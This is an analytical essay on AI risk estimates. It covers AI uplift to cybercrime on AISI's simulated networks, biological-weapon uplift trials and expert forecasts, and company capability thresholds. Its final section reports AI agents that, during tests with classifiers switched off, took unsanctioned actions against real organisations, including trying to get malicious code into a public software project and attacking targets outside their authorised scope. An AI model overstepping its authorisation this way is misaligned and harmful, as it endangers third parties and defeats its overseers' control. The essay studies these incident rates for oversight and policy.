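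| Attackers and typical attacks | Baseline harm | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled: phishing, common malware | $120 billion | 15–20% | 12% | $26.4 billion |
| Moderately skilled: email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | 10–15% | 20–30% | $23.3 billion |
| Skilled: ransomware and data theft at large firms | $150 billion | 10% | 60% | $18.0 billion |
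| Highly skilled: unknown software flaws, supply-chain attacks | $60 billion | 5% | 1% | $0.2 billion |
| State level: infrastructure, national-scale attacks | $30 billion | 2% | 0.1–0.2% | $0.01 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | | $67.9 billion |

Only the 60% in the third row comes from testing an AI model. The success rates in the bottom two rows are low because the authors expect AI to draw unskilled newcomers into difficult attacks, where most will fail.

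The detail makes the estimate look better supported than it is. The ten baseline figures were chosen to add up to $500 billion, so they are not evidence for that total. Each figure can still be checked separately. For example, the bottom row implies about seven successful attacks a year that cost at least $3 billion each on average, and incident records should be enough to confirm or refute this. Adding the rows may also count some harm twice, because the types of attack overlap, as when criminals use stolen passwords to plant ransomware.

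The estimate also depends on the choice of formula. The calculation covers only extra attempts and assumes that existing attackers do not become more successful. The paper's general equation subtracts baseline harm from all harm with AI, so it would also count any improvement among existing attackers. If the attackers in the first three rows also reached the AI-assisted success rates, they would add another $96.5 billion, more than the whole headline figure.

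### The network behind the 60%

The measured success rate comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built a cyber range, or simulated network, called "The Last Ones". It represents a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The AI model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

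Published results for this range differ. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, the first model to complete it. In early May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts in AISI's testing. Later that month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported six of ten for Mythos Preview and three of ten for GPT-5.5.

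Mythos Preview's result changed because AISI had received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model. AISI gave no reason for the change in GPT-5.5's result. The July paper combines the newer count for Mythos Preview with the older one for GPT-5.5, which makes the gap between them look larger than in either of AISI's own comparisons. It also treats the count of six as a more recent measurement without mentioning that it came from a newer checkpoint.

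Ten attempts are too few to support a firm conclusion. If two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, the split would be three and six, or more uneven, about 37% of the time by chance. The results on AISI's second range, a simulated industrial site, are better evidence of improvement. The newer checkpoint completed that range in three of ten attempts, whereas the earlier version had failed every time.

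The more serious difficulty is using the success rate on this network as the success rate of real crimes. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems. The July paper also estimates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities of the separate steps, many of them taken from the SaferAI ransomware scenario. This gives 8.4%, a seventh of its other estimate of 60%, and the paper does not resolve the difference.

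That disagreement changes the total only from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. With Mythos Preview's original result of three out of ten, the total is about $59 billion. For a model that has never completed the range, it is still $49.9 billion, because most of the harm comes from the two rows that no test result affects. Anyone deciding whether to release the next model would probably want to know how much expected harm it adds beyond the models already available. Compared with a model that cannot complete the range, Mythos Preview adds $18 billion in this calculation, all of which depends on that 60%.

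### Release conditions and the distance to the limit

The reference point for the totals is $1 billion a year, a figure taken from Californian law. Each release condition has an exposure multiplier, which gives the harm as a proportion of the harm under public access. Published weights have a multiplier of 2, since anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Access through safety filters has a multiplier between 0.45 and 0.6, depending on the attacker. For trusted access, open only to vetted customers under monitoring, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled attackers to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers more easily.

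| Release condition | Added harm, $100 billion baseline | Added harm, $500 billion baseline | Added harm, $1 trillion baseline | Central estimate compared with $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion | 136 times higher |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion | 68 times higher |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion | 39 times higher |
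| Trusted access | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion | 3 times lower |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion | over 100 times lower |

How accurate an estimate needs to be depends on the last column. For public access, the central estimate could be 68 times too high and access would still breach the limit. The tenfold uncertainty about the baseline doesn't change this result. Even if worldwide cybercrime cost no more than the losses reported to the FBI, the added harm would be about $2.3 billion. Public access breaches the limit if it increases the cost of cybercrime by more than 0.2%, an increase that people who doubt every figure in the calculation may still find believable.

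Expected harm under trusted access also stays below $1 billion across the whole baseline range, but the margin is small. It would exceed $1 billion if the multipliers were too low by a factor of 1.6 at the top of the range, or 3.2 at the centre, and nobody has measured them. If vetting and monitoring left 5% of the exposure to skilled criminals, instead of the assumed 0.9%, that change alone would push the central estimate above $1 billion. The human and AI estimators in the SaferAI study differed by more than this on a single scenario, so estimates of that quality can't settle whether trusted access is safe enough.

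What safeguards would have to achieve follows from dividing the limit by the harm under public access:

largest acceptable multiplier = $1 billion ÷ $67.9 billion = 0.0147, or about 1.5%

Safeguards must therefore remove 98.5% of the exposure that public access would create. Removing 90% would still leave $6.8 billion of added harm. The share of exposure that can remain depends on the baseline, falling from 7.4% at $100 billion to 0.74% at $1 trillion.

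To find out whether a company meets the target, an auditor would need to measure what goes into the multiplier. The paper breaks it down as

multiplier = access × retained capability × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Access is the share of attackers who get in. Retained capability is how much of the model's dangerous ability they can still use, and throughput is how much they can do with it. Detection failure is how often monitoring misses them, and leakage covers routes such as theft of the weights. Auditors could test how often identity checks accept a false applicant, or how often attackers get past the model's refusals. But the first four factors are not independent. A criminal using a respectable company's stolen account passes the identity check and also looks normal to the people monitoring the service, so multiplying the average rates would understate the exposure.

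A company could also meet the 1.5% target while still letting in the most skilled attackers. The target is an average weighted by estimated harm, and the calculation assigns almost no harm to them. If trusted access did nothing to stop the top two groups, the total would rise from $0.32 billion to only $0.55 billion. A regulator worried about hostile states would need a separate limit for them, or much better evidence that AI gives them as little help as assumed in the calculation.

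### Benefits to defenders, and the unit of the limit

The $67.9 billion estimate does not account for defenders, who can use the same model to find and repair vulnerabilities or to spot fraud. The paper tests the effect of defensive AI by assuming it cancels part of the added harm from the two least skilled groups, which make up 73% of the total. An offset of 25% reduces the estimate to $55.5 billion, 50% to $43.1 billion and 75% to $30.7 billion. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from these two groups, $18.25 billion would remain.

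Under this test, defensive AI can only offset attacks that AI has added. But it could also prevent some of the $500 billion of crime that would happen anyway, and a 14% reduction there would outweigh the entire $67.9 billion. Nobody knows whether a reduction that large is realistic. Without a matching estimate for defence, the calculation can show that public access helps criminals do more damage, but not that it makes the world worse off. Whoever sets a risk threshold would still have to decide whether it applies to gross or net harm.

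The $1 billion reference has a different problem. In the law it refers to a single incident, but the paper compares it with a yearly total. Almost three-quarters of that total comes from attacks assumed to cost between $10,000 and $550,000 each. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and uses the figure only to give a sense of scale. Still, whether the estimated harm exceeds $1 billion can depend on whether it is counted per incident or per year.

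The invented case earlier set a limit of one percentage point on the rise in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack. Only the two state-level types of attack in the calculation have an average cost above $1 billion. Under public access, AI adds 0.0024 successful attacks a year to one type and 0.00024 to the other. Together, that is about one extra attack every 380 years, or a rise of 0.26 percentage points in the yearly chance. The release would therefore pass this limit, even though it exceeds the annual limit 68 times over.

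It might not pass for long, because averages don't show how bad the worst cases are. In the calculation, supply-chain attacks, in which an intruder corrupts software that many organisations use, cost $500 million on average, and AI adds about one success every three years. If one in ten of those cost $1 billion or more, AI would raise the chance of such an attack by almost four percentage points a year. To apply a limit on single incidents, analysts need to know how widely the damage from successful attacks varies, but the calculation contains only averages.

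### A trigger that one success sets off

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a capability threshold as a common minimum for all companies, instead of tying safeguards to these sums. A model would need extra safeguards once its rate of complete attacks on AISI's range is distinguishable from zero, given 100 million tokens and a number of attempts fixed in advance. The threshold is crossed when the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for a success rate based on a small number of trials, is above zero. This test is meant to keep the result from depending on one lucky run.

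This gives no protection against luck. With one success in n trials, the lower end of the usual 95% interval is

1 − 0.975^(1/n)

With one success, the lower end of the interval is 0.25% for ten trials and 0.0025% for a thousand. It keeps shrinking as the number of trials grows but never reaches zero. With no successes, it is exactly zero. Requiring the lower end to exceed zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one success, however many attempts the model has had.

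The rule is right in a narrow sense, since one genuine success proves that a model's success rate isn't zero. But whether the model crosses the threshold depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 10% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. Fixing the number of attempts in advance stops testers from continuing until they get the result they want. A company could still choose a small number, and the paper doesn't specify how many attempts are required.

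An alternative is to require the lower end to exceed some positive rate, such as 5%. A model would then need three successes in ten attempts. Mythos Preview meets this requirement on both of its published results, while GPT-5.5 meets it with three successes out of ten but not with two. The paper favors zero because any positive rate would be open to dispute. That concern is reasonable, but the number of attempts is open to much the same dispute, though less visibly.

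Failures are just as easy to misread. The paper puts the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview's predecessor, below 5% because the model completed the range in none of ten attempts. At 95% confidence, ten failures show only that the rate is below about 26%, and it would take 59 failures without a success to show that it is below 5%. A larger budget can also turn failure into success. AISI found that results were still improving at 100 million tokens, and an attacker with more money could go beyond that.

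According to the paper, its trigger would stand even if the dollar figures were revised, because it marks the point at which models began to complete whole attacks. That makes the trigger less vulnerable to errors in the estimate, but it also means the estimate did not determine where the threshold lies. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completes the range already adds $49.9 billion a year in expected harm under public access. If $1 billion were the limit, safeguards would have to begin well before this trigger.

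### Checking the estimate against later evidence

Undefended networks are becoming too easy a test for newer models. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, uses its own set of simulations, so its scores aren't directly comparable with AISI's. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model had an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Once every new model scores close to 100% on an undefended network, the test can't show which is more capable, and an estimate of real harm needs success rates against defenders who respond. AISI has said it plans simulated networks with active monitoring and incident response.

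Data on real cybercrime could also help check the estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, some sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that its launch led to no catastrophe. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but hardly against the July calculation. With two attacks in ten completed and the multipliers for filtered access, that calculation gives about $33 billion of added harm a year for a model like GPT-5.5, mostly from attacks that cost well under $1 million each. The added harm is about 7% of a baseline that nobody knows to within a factor of two, so it would not be visible in worldwide totals.

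Records of one type of attack would be more useful. For ransomware against small firms, the calculation implies that filtered access raises yearly losses by about 9%, which researchers could compare with insurance claims, ransom payments and surveys of victims. They would still have to separate the effect of AI from other causes of year-to-year change, such as arrests, better backups and the price of the cryptocurrencies used to pay ransoms.

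## AI-assisted biological weapons: an estimate with key measurements missing

Analysts can correct a bad guess about cybercrime because criminals attempt it every day and leave records. Successful biological attacks, however, are extremely rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore does not reach a total for biology like the $67.9 billion in its cyber estimate, although it applies the same method. It gives no value for the number of attempts or the deaths per successful attack, and it leaves the probability of success as a formula.

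The number of attempts depends on people's motives, which no test of a model can measure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people, and that one of them would eventually kill millions if doing so became easy. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most people don't want to commit terrorism. According to the same article, those who do rarely have the biological expertise and resources. This disagreement matters because expected harm would be a hundred times higher with ten serious attempts a year than with one a decade.

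### How the steps combine

The risk model in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* has six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. Lack of information is the main barrier at ideation. Later stages depend more on materials, equipment and tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by practice and hard to put into words. If an attacker must complete every stage, the probability of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of completing each stage given success in the earlier ones, as in a cyberattack.

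The table shows a simplified attack with four steps. All the numbers are invented.

| Invented case | Planning | Materials | Laboratory work | Release | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 4,000 |
| AI makes planning certain to succeed | 100% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 1 in 2,000 |
| AI doubles the chance at the other three steps | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 1 in 500 |
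| Without AI, three routes each for materials and release | 50% | 27% | 5% | 27% | 1 in 545 |
| The same routes, and AI makes planning certain to succeed | 100% | 27% | 5% | 27% | 1 in 272 |

Planning succeeds half the time, so even perfect advice can only double the overall chance of success. Laboratory work succeeds one time in 20, so perfect help there could raise it twentyfold. Modest help spread over the three harder steps raises it eightfold. Information alone may therefore add little risk while the physical steps stay hard, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that they may not stay hard for long. Chatbots mostly supply information, whereas AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation could lower the other barriers.

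An attack is more likely to succeed if there are alternative ways to complete a step. If an attacker can try three routes, and each independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A risk model that includes only one of the routes makes the attack look harder than it is. The extra routes would add much less if the failures were related. For example, a team that fails at one route through carelessness would probably fail at the others too. Experts disagree about how much the stages of a real attack allow for such alternatives.

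In the table, perfect planning doubles the chance of success whether or not there are alternative routes, so an uplift trial would give the same ratio in both cases. But the probability rises by 0.025 percentage points without alternative routes and by 0.18 points with them. A regulator who limits the added probability can't calculate it from the ratio alone.

### Where the tests stop

Most biological tests of AI measure knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the non-profit SecureBio, has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments fail and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. Novices with AI help scored 28%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own. So even on a written test, with no laboratory work involved, novices failed to get much of the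 models' knowledge out of them.

New models do so well on older planning questions that evaluators can no longer use the results to distinguish between them. Tests of formulation are scarce, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found none specific to delivery. Developers are adding tests, but some involve no physical laboratory work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model had to carry out simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms.

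Anthropic's uplift trials with experts cover more of an attack, but they score written protocols. Claude Opus 4 multiplied these scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the doubling that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning level. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and the figures came without confidence intervals, so chance could explain both why Opus 4.5 fell short of the warning level and why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful.

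AI seems to help much less with physical laboratory work than with computer-based tasks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The review found no comparable effect in the laboratory.

### A trial with 153 novices

The laboratory evidence comes mainly from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI, while the other could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four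 hours a day in an equipped laboratory, without instruction, on tasks that resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and then produce a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With counts this small, AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

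People with AI did get further. Among them, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Their completion rate was also higher at 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned beforehand, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

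The interval includes the possibilities that AI makes novices a quarter less likely to succeed, makes no difference, or more than doubles their chances. If the statistical model is sound, a tripling is unlikely. The result could therefore settle a decision if the limit were a threefold uplift on a laboratory task, but not if it were twofold.

The analysis that produced the 1.42 puts the uplift for the core sequence at only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 to each core task and multiplying would wrongly give 2.9, or 18 using the top of the interval around 1.42. The estimate also can't be extended to a whole attack, because the organisers supplied the materials and the laboratory, simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

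Even so, whether a result like this one crosses a threshold depends heavily on how the threshold treats uncertainty. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* suggests that a future threshold could require safeguards when the 90th percentile of estimated uplift exceeds a figure such as 2, which means at least a one-in-ten chance that AI more than doubles an attacker's success. A rough calculation from the trial's intervals puts the 90th percentile at 2.1 for a typical task and 1.9 for the core sequence. Both are very close to 2, even though the trial found no statistically significant effect on its main outcome. The trial couldn't trigger such a threshold, however, because the proposal concerns whole attacks and the hardest stages in them.

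### Bad advice, and newer models

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that the novices needed to see how the work is done. But when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. If bad advice held the novices back, that barrier is already much lower, but better answers may not help them much if they mainly lacked practice.

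Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on lab inexperience to prevent misuse, because the simplest forms of misuse require only basic skills. They base this judgement on long laboratory experience, and the low completion rates in the trial count somewhat against it. But participants had eight weeks, and someone with a serious motive could take longer.

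Repeating the trial with current models would help settle the matter, but nobody appears to have done so publicly as of November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller study of written plans, run by the AI developer Reflection. Nine of the ten novices who used Reflection's Beam model scored zero, as did eight of the ten who used a rival model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. Ten people per group are too few to establish that, because even when only one in ten scores above zero, the true share could be almost 40%. Comparing two AI models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search. Reflection says its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

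Trials like this are slow compared with the pace of model releases. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Hong trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range of what leading biology benchmarks cost, and he considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies can apply to each model. Between trials, a company would release models on the basis of the quicker tests, then tighten the safeguards if a trial's results were worrying. It could no longer do so for a model whose weights it had published.

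### Forecasts of an epidemic

Since there is no record of attacks to count, estimates of total risk rely on expert elicitation. In 2025, for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that probability would change if AI achieved certain results in early 2026, and if companies and governments took countermeasures. The table gives the experts' answers, and the generalists' were similar.

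| Condition | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with closed models protected against jailbreaks and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

According to the last two rows, the countermeasures would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 90%. The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. The experts estimated a slightly higher risk given a high score on a written test than given that half of all non-experts could actually make a virus, even though a high score is at most a sign that AI might help people make one. Medians from 46 people are imprecise, so the difference may be noise. But if the panel could not separate these two conditions, its answers are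 too coarse to support fine distinctions between models.

The capability forecasts proved wrong within months. Most experts expected AI to reach the specified results between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists on the test by April 2025. Taken literally, the panel's conditional forecast would then put the risk at about 1.5%. However, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the institute in which the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose because the 77 forecasters in that survey were a different group and their question also covered outbreaks with $1 trillion in damages. It still suggests that people may find a hypothetical test result more alarming than one a model has already achieved.

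The median also doesn't show how widely the forecasters disagreed. In the later survey, a quarter of them put the probability at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

Estimating the expected harm from epidemics requires both their probability and the number of deaths they would cause. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti estimates that if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise pathogens as complex as influenza, and helped them plan attacks, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. The published summary gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 deaths, and describes all the forecasts as highly uncertain. Dividing the added deaths by the added probability gives an average of about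 1.4 million deaths per epidemic in the first version and 2 million in the summary.

The institute's forecasts cover any epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. A rise of 1.2 percentage points in the annual probability of such an epidemic therefore means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, or about 17,000 if the average epidemic kills 1.4 million. Californian law counts an incident as catastrophic at 50 casualties, so the forecasts leave out most of the attacks that a limit based on that law would cover.

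### Checking a probability of 0.3%

If the true risk is 0.3% a year, such an epidemic happens about once every 333 years. The chance of a decade without one is 97% at that rate and 86% at 1.5%, so a quiet decade would barely help distinguish the two rates. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent attacks still sets an upper bound on the risk. By the rule of three, 50 years without a deliberate attack on this scale give a bound of 6% a year, 20 times the median forecast. Nearly all those years also came before any AI could have helped with an attack.

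Forecasters' accuracy can be tested on related questions that are answered sooner. Before the results of the Hong trial were known, the 77 forecasters' median prediction was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% would with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters, who have strong records of accurate forecasting, came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

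Together with the 2025 study, these results show that forecasters underestimated how soon AI would do well on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. These errors may partly cancel out in a risk model, so an analyst who corrected only one of them could end up with a less accurate total.

It is also unclear whether skill at predicting a trial carries over to predicting an epidemic. Parry and colleagues looked separately at the 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately. Their median estimate for the epidemic was 0.18%, close to everyone else's, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed, but participants had seen one another's forecasts by then, and people can converge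 on a wrong answer.

Checking individual steps in the risk model is more promising. The forecasters said that if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median for the epidemic would be 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore roughly double their estimate of the risk. They also predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial, and 11% in 2030. Researchers can test those two predictions, though not the step from laboratory success to an epidemic. Nobody can validate the overall estimate against attacks that have never happened, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* argues, but that shouldn't discourage researchers from checking the steps that people can safely attempt.

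For now, forecasters disagree too much for a risk threshold to determine whether a model is released. Suppose a regulator allowed a model to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of an epidemic, and everyone agreed that the model would multiply the existing risk by five. A forecaster who put the existing risk at 0.005% would expect an increase of 0.02 points and approve the release, while one who put it at 0.3% would expect an increase of 1.2 points and refuse. Both would still prefer a safeguard that removes 90% of the added risk to one that removes 10%. Forecasts can therefore help developers and governments choose between safeguards long before they are reliable enough to settle a release decision.

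### Capability thresholds that are hard to apply

Developers prefer capability thresholds because they consider them easier to measure, but in biology that advantage is small. Anthropic's lower threshold applies to models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds create and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the model's safety tests: "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". More testing won't remove all of that doubt, because even people who accepted the 1.42 from the Hong trial as exact could disagree about whether it amounts to significant help.

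Anthropic's upper threshold concerns models that could help better-resourced groups seeking to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic concedes in the system card that, taken "at face value", the wording would cover Opus 4.7 and many earlier models. It considers that reading too literal, concludes that Opus 4.7 does not pass the threshold, and says it will probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the danger, but outsiders can't check whether a model passes a threshold if the company decides how to interpret it after testing.

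Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer specifies which test results would mean a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it calls for a compelling argument that the model does not significantly increase the likelihood that individuals or small teams will cause catastrophic harm. This is a risk threshold without numbers. Applying it requires the same judgements about attempts, success and harm that a risk estimate would make explicit.

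Developers have responded to the uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower threshold. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its "High" threshold for biology, but treated the model as if it did. According to Hindustan Times, Google also strengthened its precautions that year, because the companies could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background build biological weapons.

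A company can follow this rule without a risk estimate, and doing so is probably sensible as long as safeguards have few drawbacks. Righetti wants companies to build safeguards before a trial proves the need, because development takes months. But safeguards block some legitimate scientific questions, and a company can't work out how strict to make them, or when to relax them, just from being unable to rule out a danger. Companies could at least state in advance which trial result would make them change their safeguards. The Hong trial has made this easier by measuring how often novices succeed without AI. Righetti suggests that if a future trial found an uplift of, say, 15 percentage points, people would now better understand what it meant.

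## AI agents acting without authorisation: when test results do not predict deployment

An AI agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Evaluators can give an agent the same task hundreds of times and count how often it does something nobody authorised, whereas they cannot ask volunteers to attempt a biological attack. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations during tests, and evaluators began to publish how often such behaviour occurred. These rates vary enormously with the conditions of the test, and ordinary use differs from all of those conditions. This makes it hard for a regulator to compare the rates with a risk threshold, as aircraft engineers do with the failure rates of components.

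### Ten runs out of 122

AISI found its best-known case by accident. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a comparison of two simulated networks, which seven models tried to break into across 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

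The overall rate was 8.2% (10 of 122 runs; 95% Clopper–Pearson interval 4.0% to 14.6%), but rates differed between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten cases, in 43 runs (21%; interval 10% to 36%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one, in 35 runs (3%; interval 0.07% to 15%), and the other five models had none in 44. If AISI had run Mythos 5 half as often, the overall rate would have been about 5.5%, with no change in any model's behaviour.

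The interval is also valid only if the runs were independent, and they weren't. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind. If only two of the runs went wrong independently, the relevant count is closer to 2 in 122, with an interval from 0.2% to 5.8%.

AISI then built a simulation of this kind of situation, in which other AI models produced the responses that seemed to come from the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the test's scope, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives different figures for what appears to be the same evaluation. Astra misbehaved in 60 of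 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The two models rank the other way round in OpenAI's own tests. In one, OpenAI gave agents extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier target nearby that they were not authorised to attack. In another, OpenAI simulated coding tasks from its own staff and counted serious unauthorised actions.

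| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attacks on software outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI's planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Sol's rate differs by a factor of about 400 between the last two rows. Some of that difference is expected because OpenAI deliberately chose the hardest hacking tasks. But AISI's simulation and OpenAI's planted target both concern agents that go out of bounds during difficult hacking tasks, and a different model does worse in each. A regulator with only one of these results could easily restrict the wrong model.

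### From a test rate to a deployment rate

To turn a test result into a forecast, analysts need at least three further quantities:

harmful actions = agent runs × share of runs like the test × rate in the test × share that safeguards fail to stop

Suppose a company handles a million agent runs a day, 0.1% of them are as difficult and permissive as AISI's test, and safeguards stop 95% of unsanctioned actions. If agents take unsanctioned actions in 8.2% of those difficult runs, as in AISI's test, about four runs a day would end in an unsanctioned action that nobody stops. But the share of similar runs and the safeguards' success rate are invented for this example, and the company doesn't really know either. If the share could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, and safeguards could miss between 1% and 20% of unsanctioned actions, the daily number lies between 0.04 and 292 once the statistical uncertainty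 in AISI's test is included. That uncertainty contributes less than a factor of four to the 7,300-fold range, so more test runs would hardly narrow it.

The share of similar runs is hard to estimate because the circumstances were so specific. AISI had misconfigured the instructions in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit instructions about what internet use was allowed. Although most customers never ask for a cyberattack, they do give vague instructions and impossible tasks.

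Anthropic's figures show that the incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought its models might have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which they broke into real systems. These incidents involved six runs, or one in 23,500. After discovering a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. That brought the total to seven runs, or one in 69 million. AISI's figure is one in 12. A threshold for misbehaviour would therefore have to specify what kind of run it counts.

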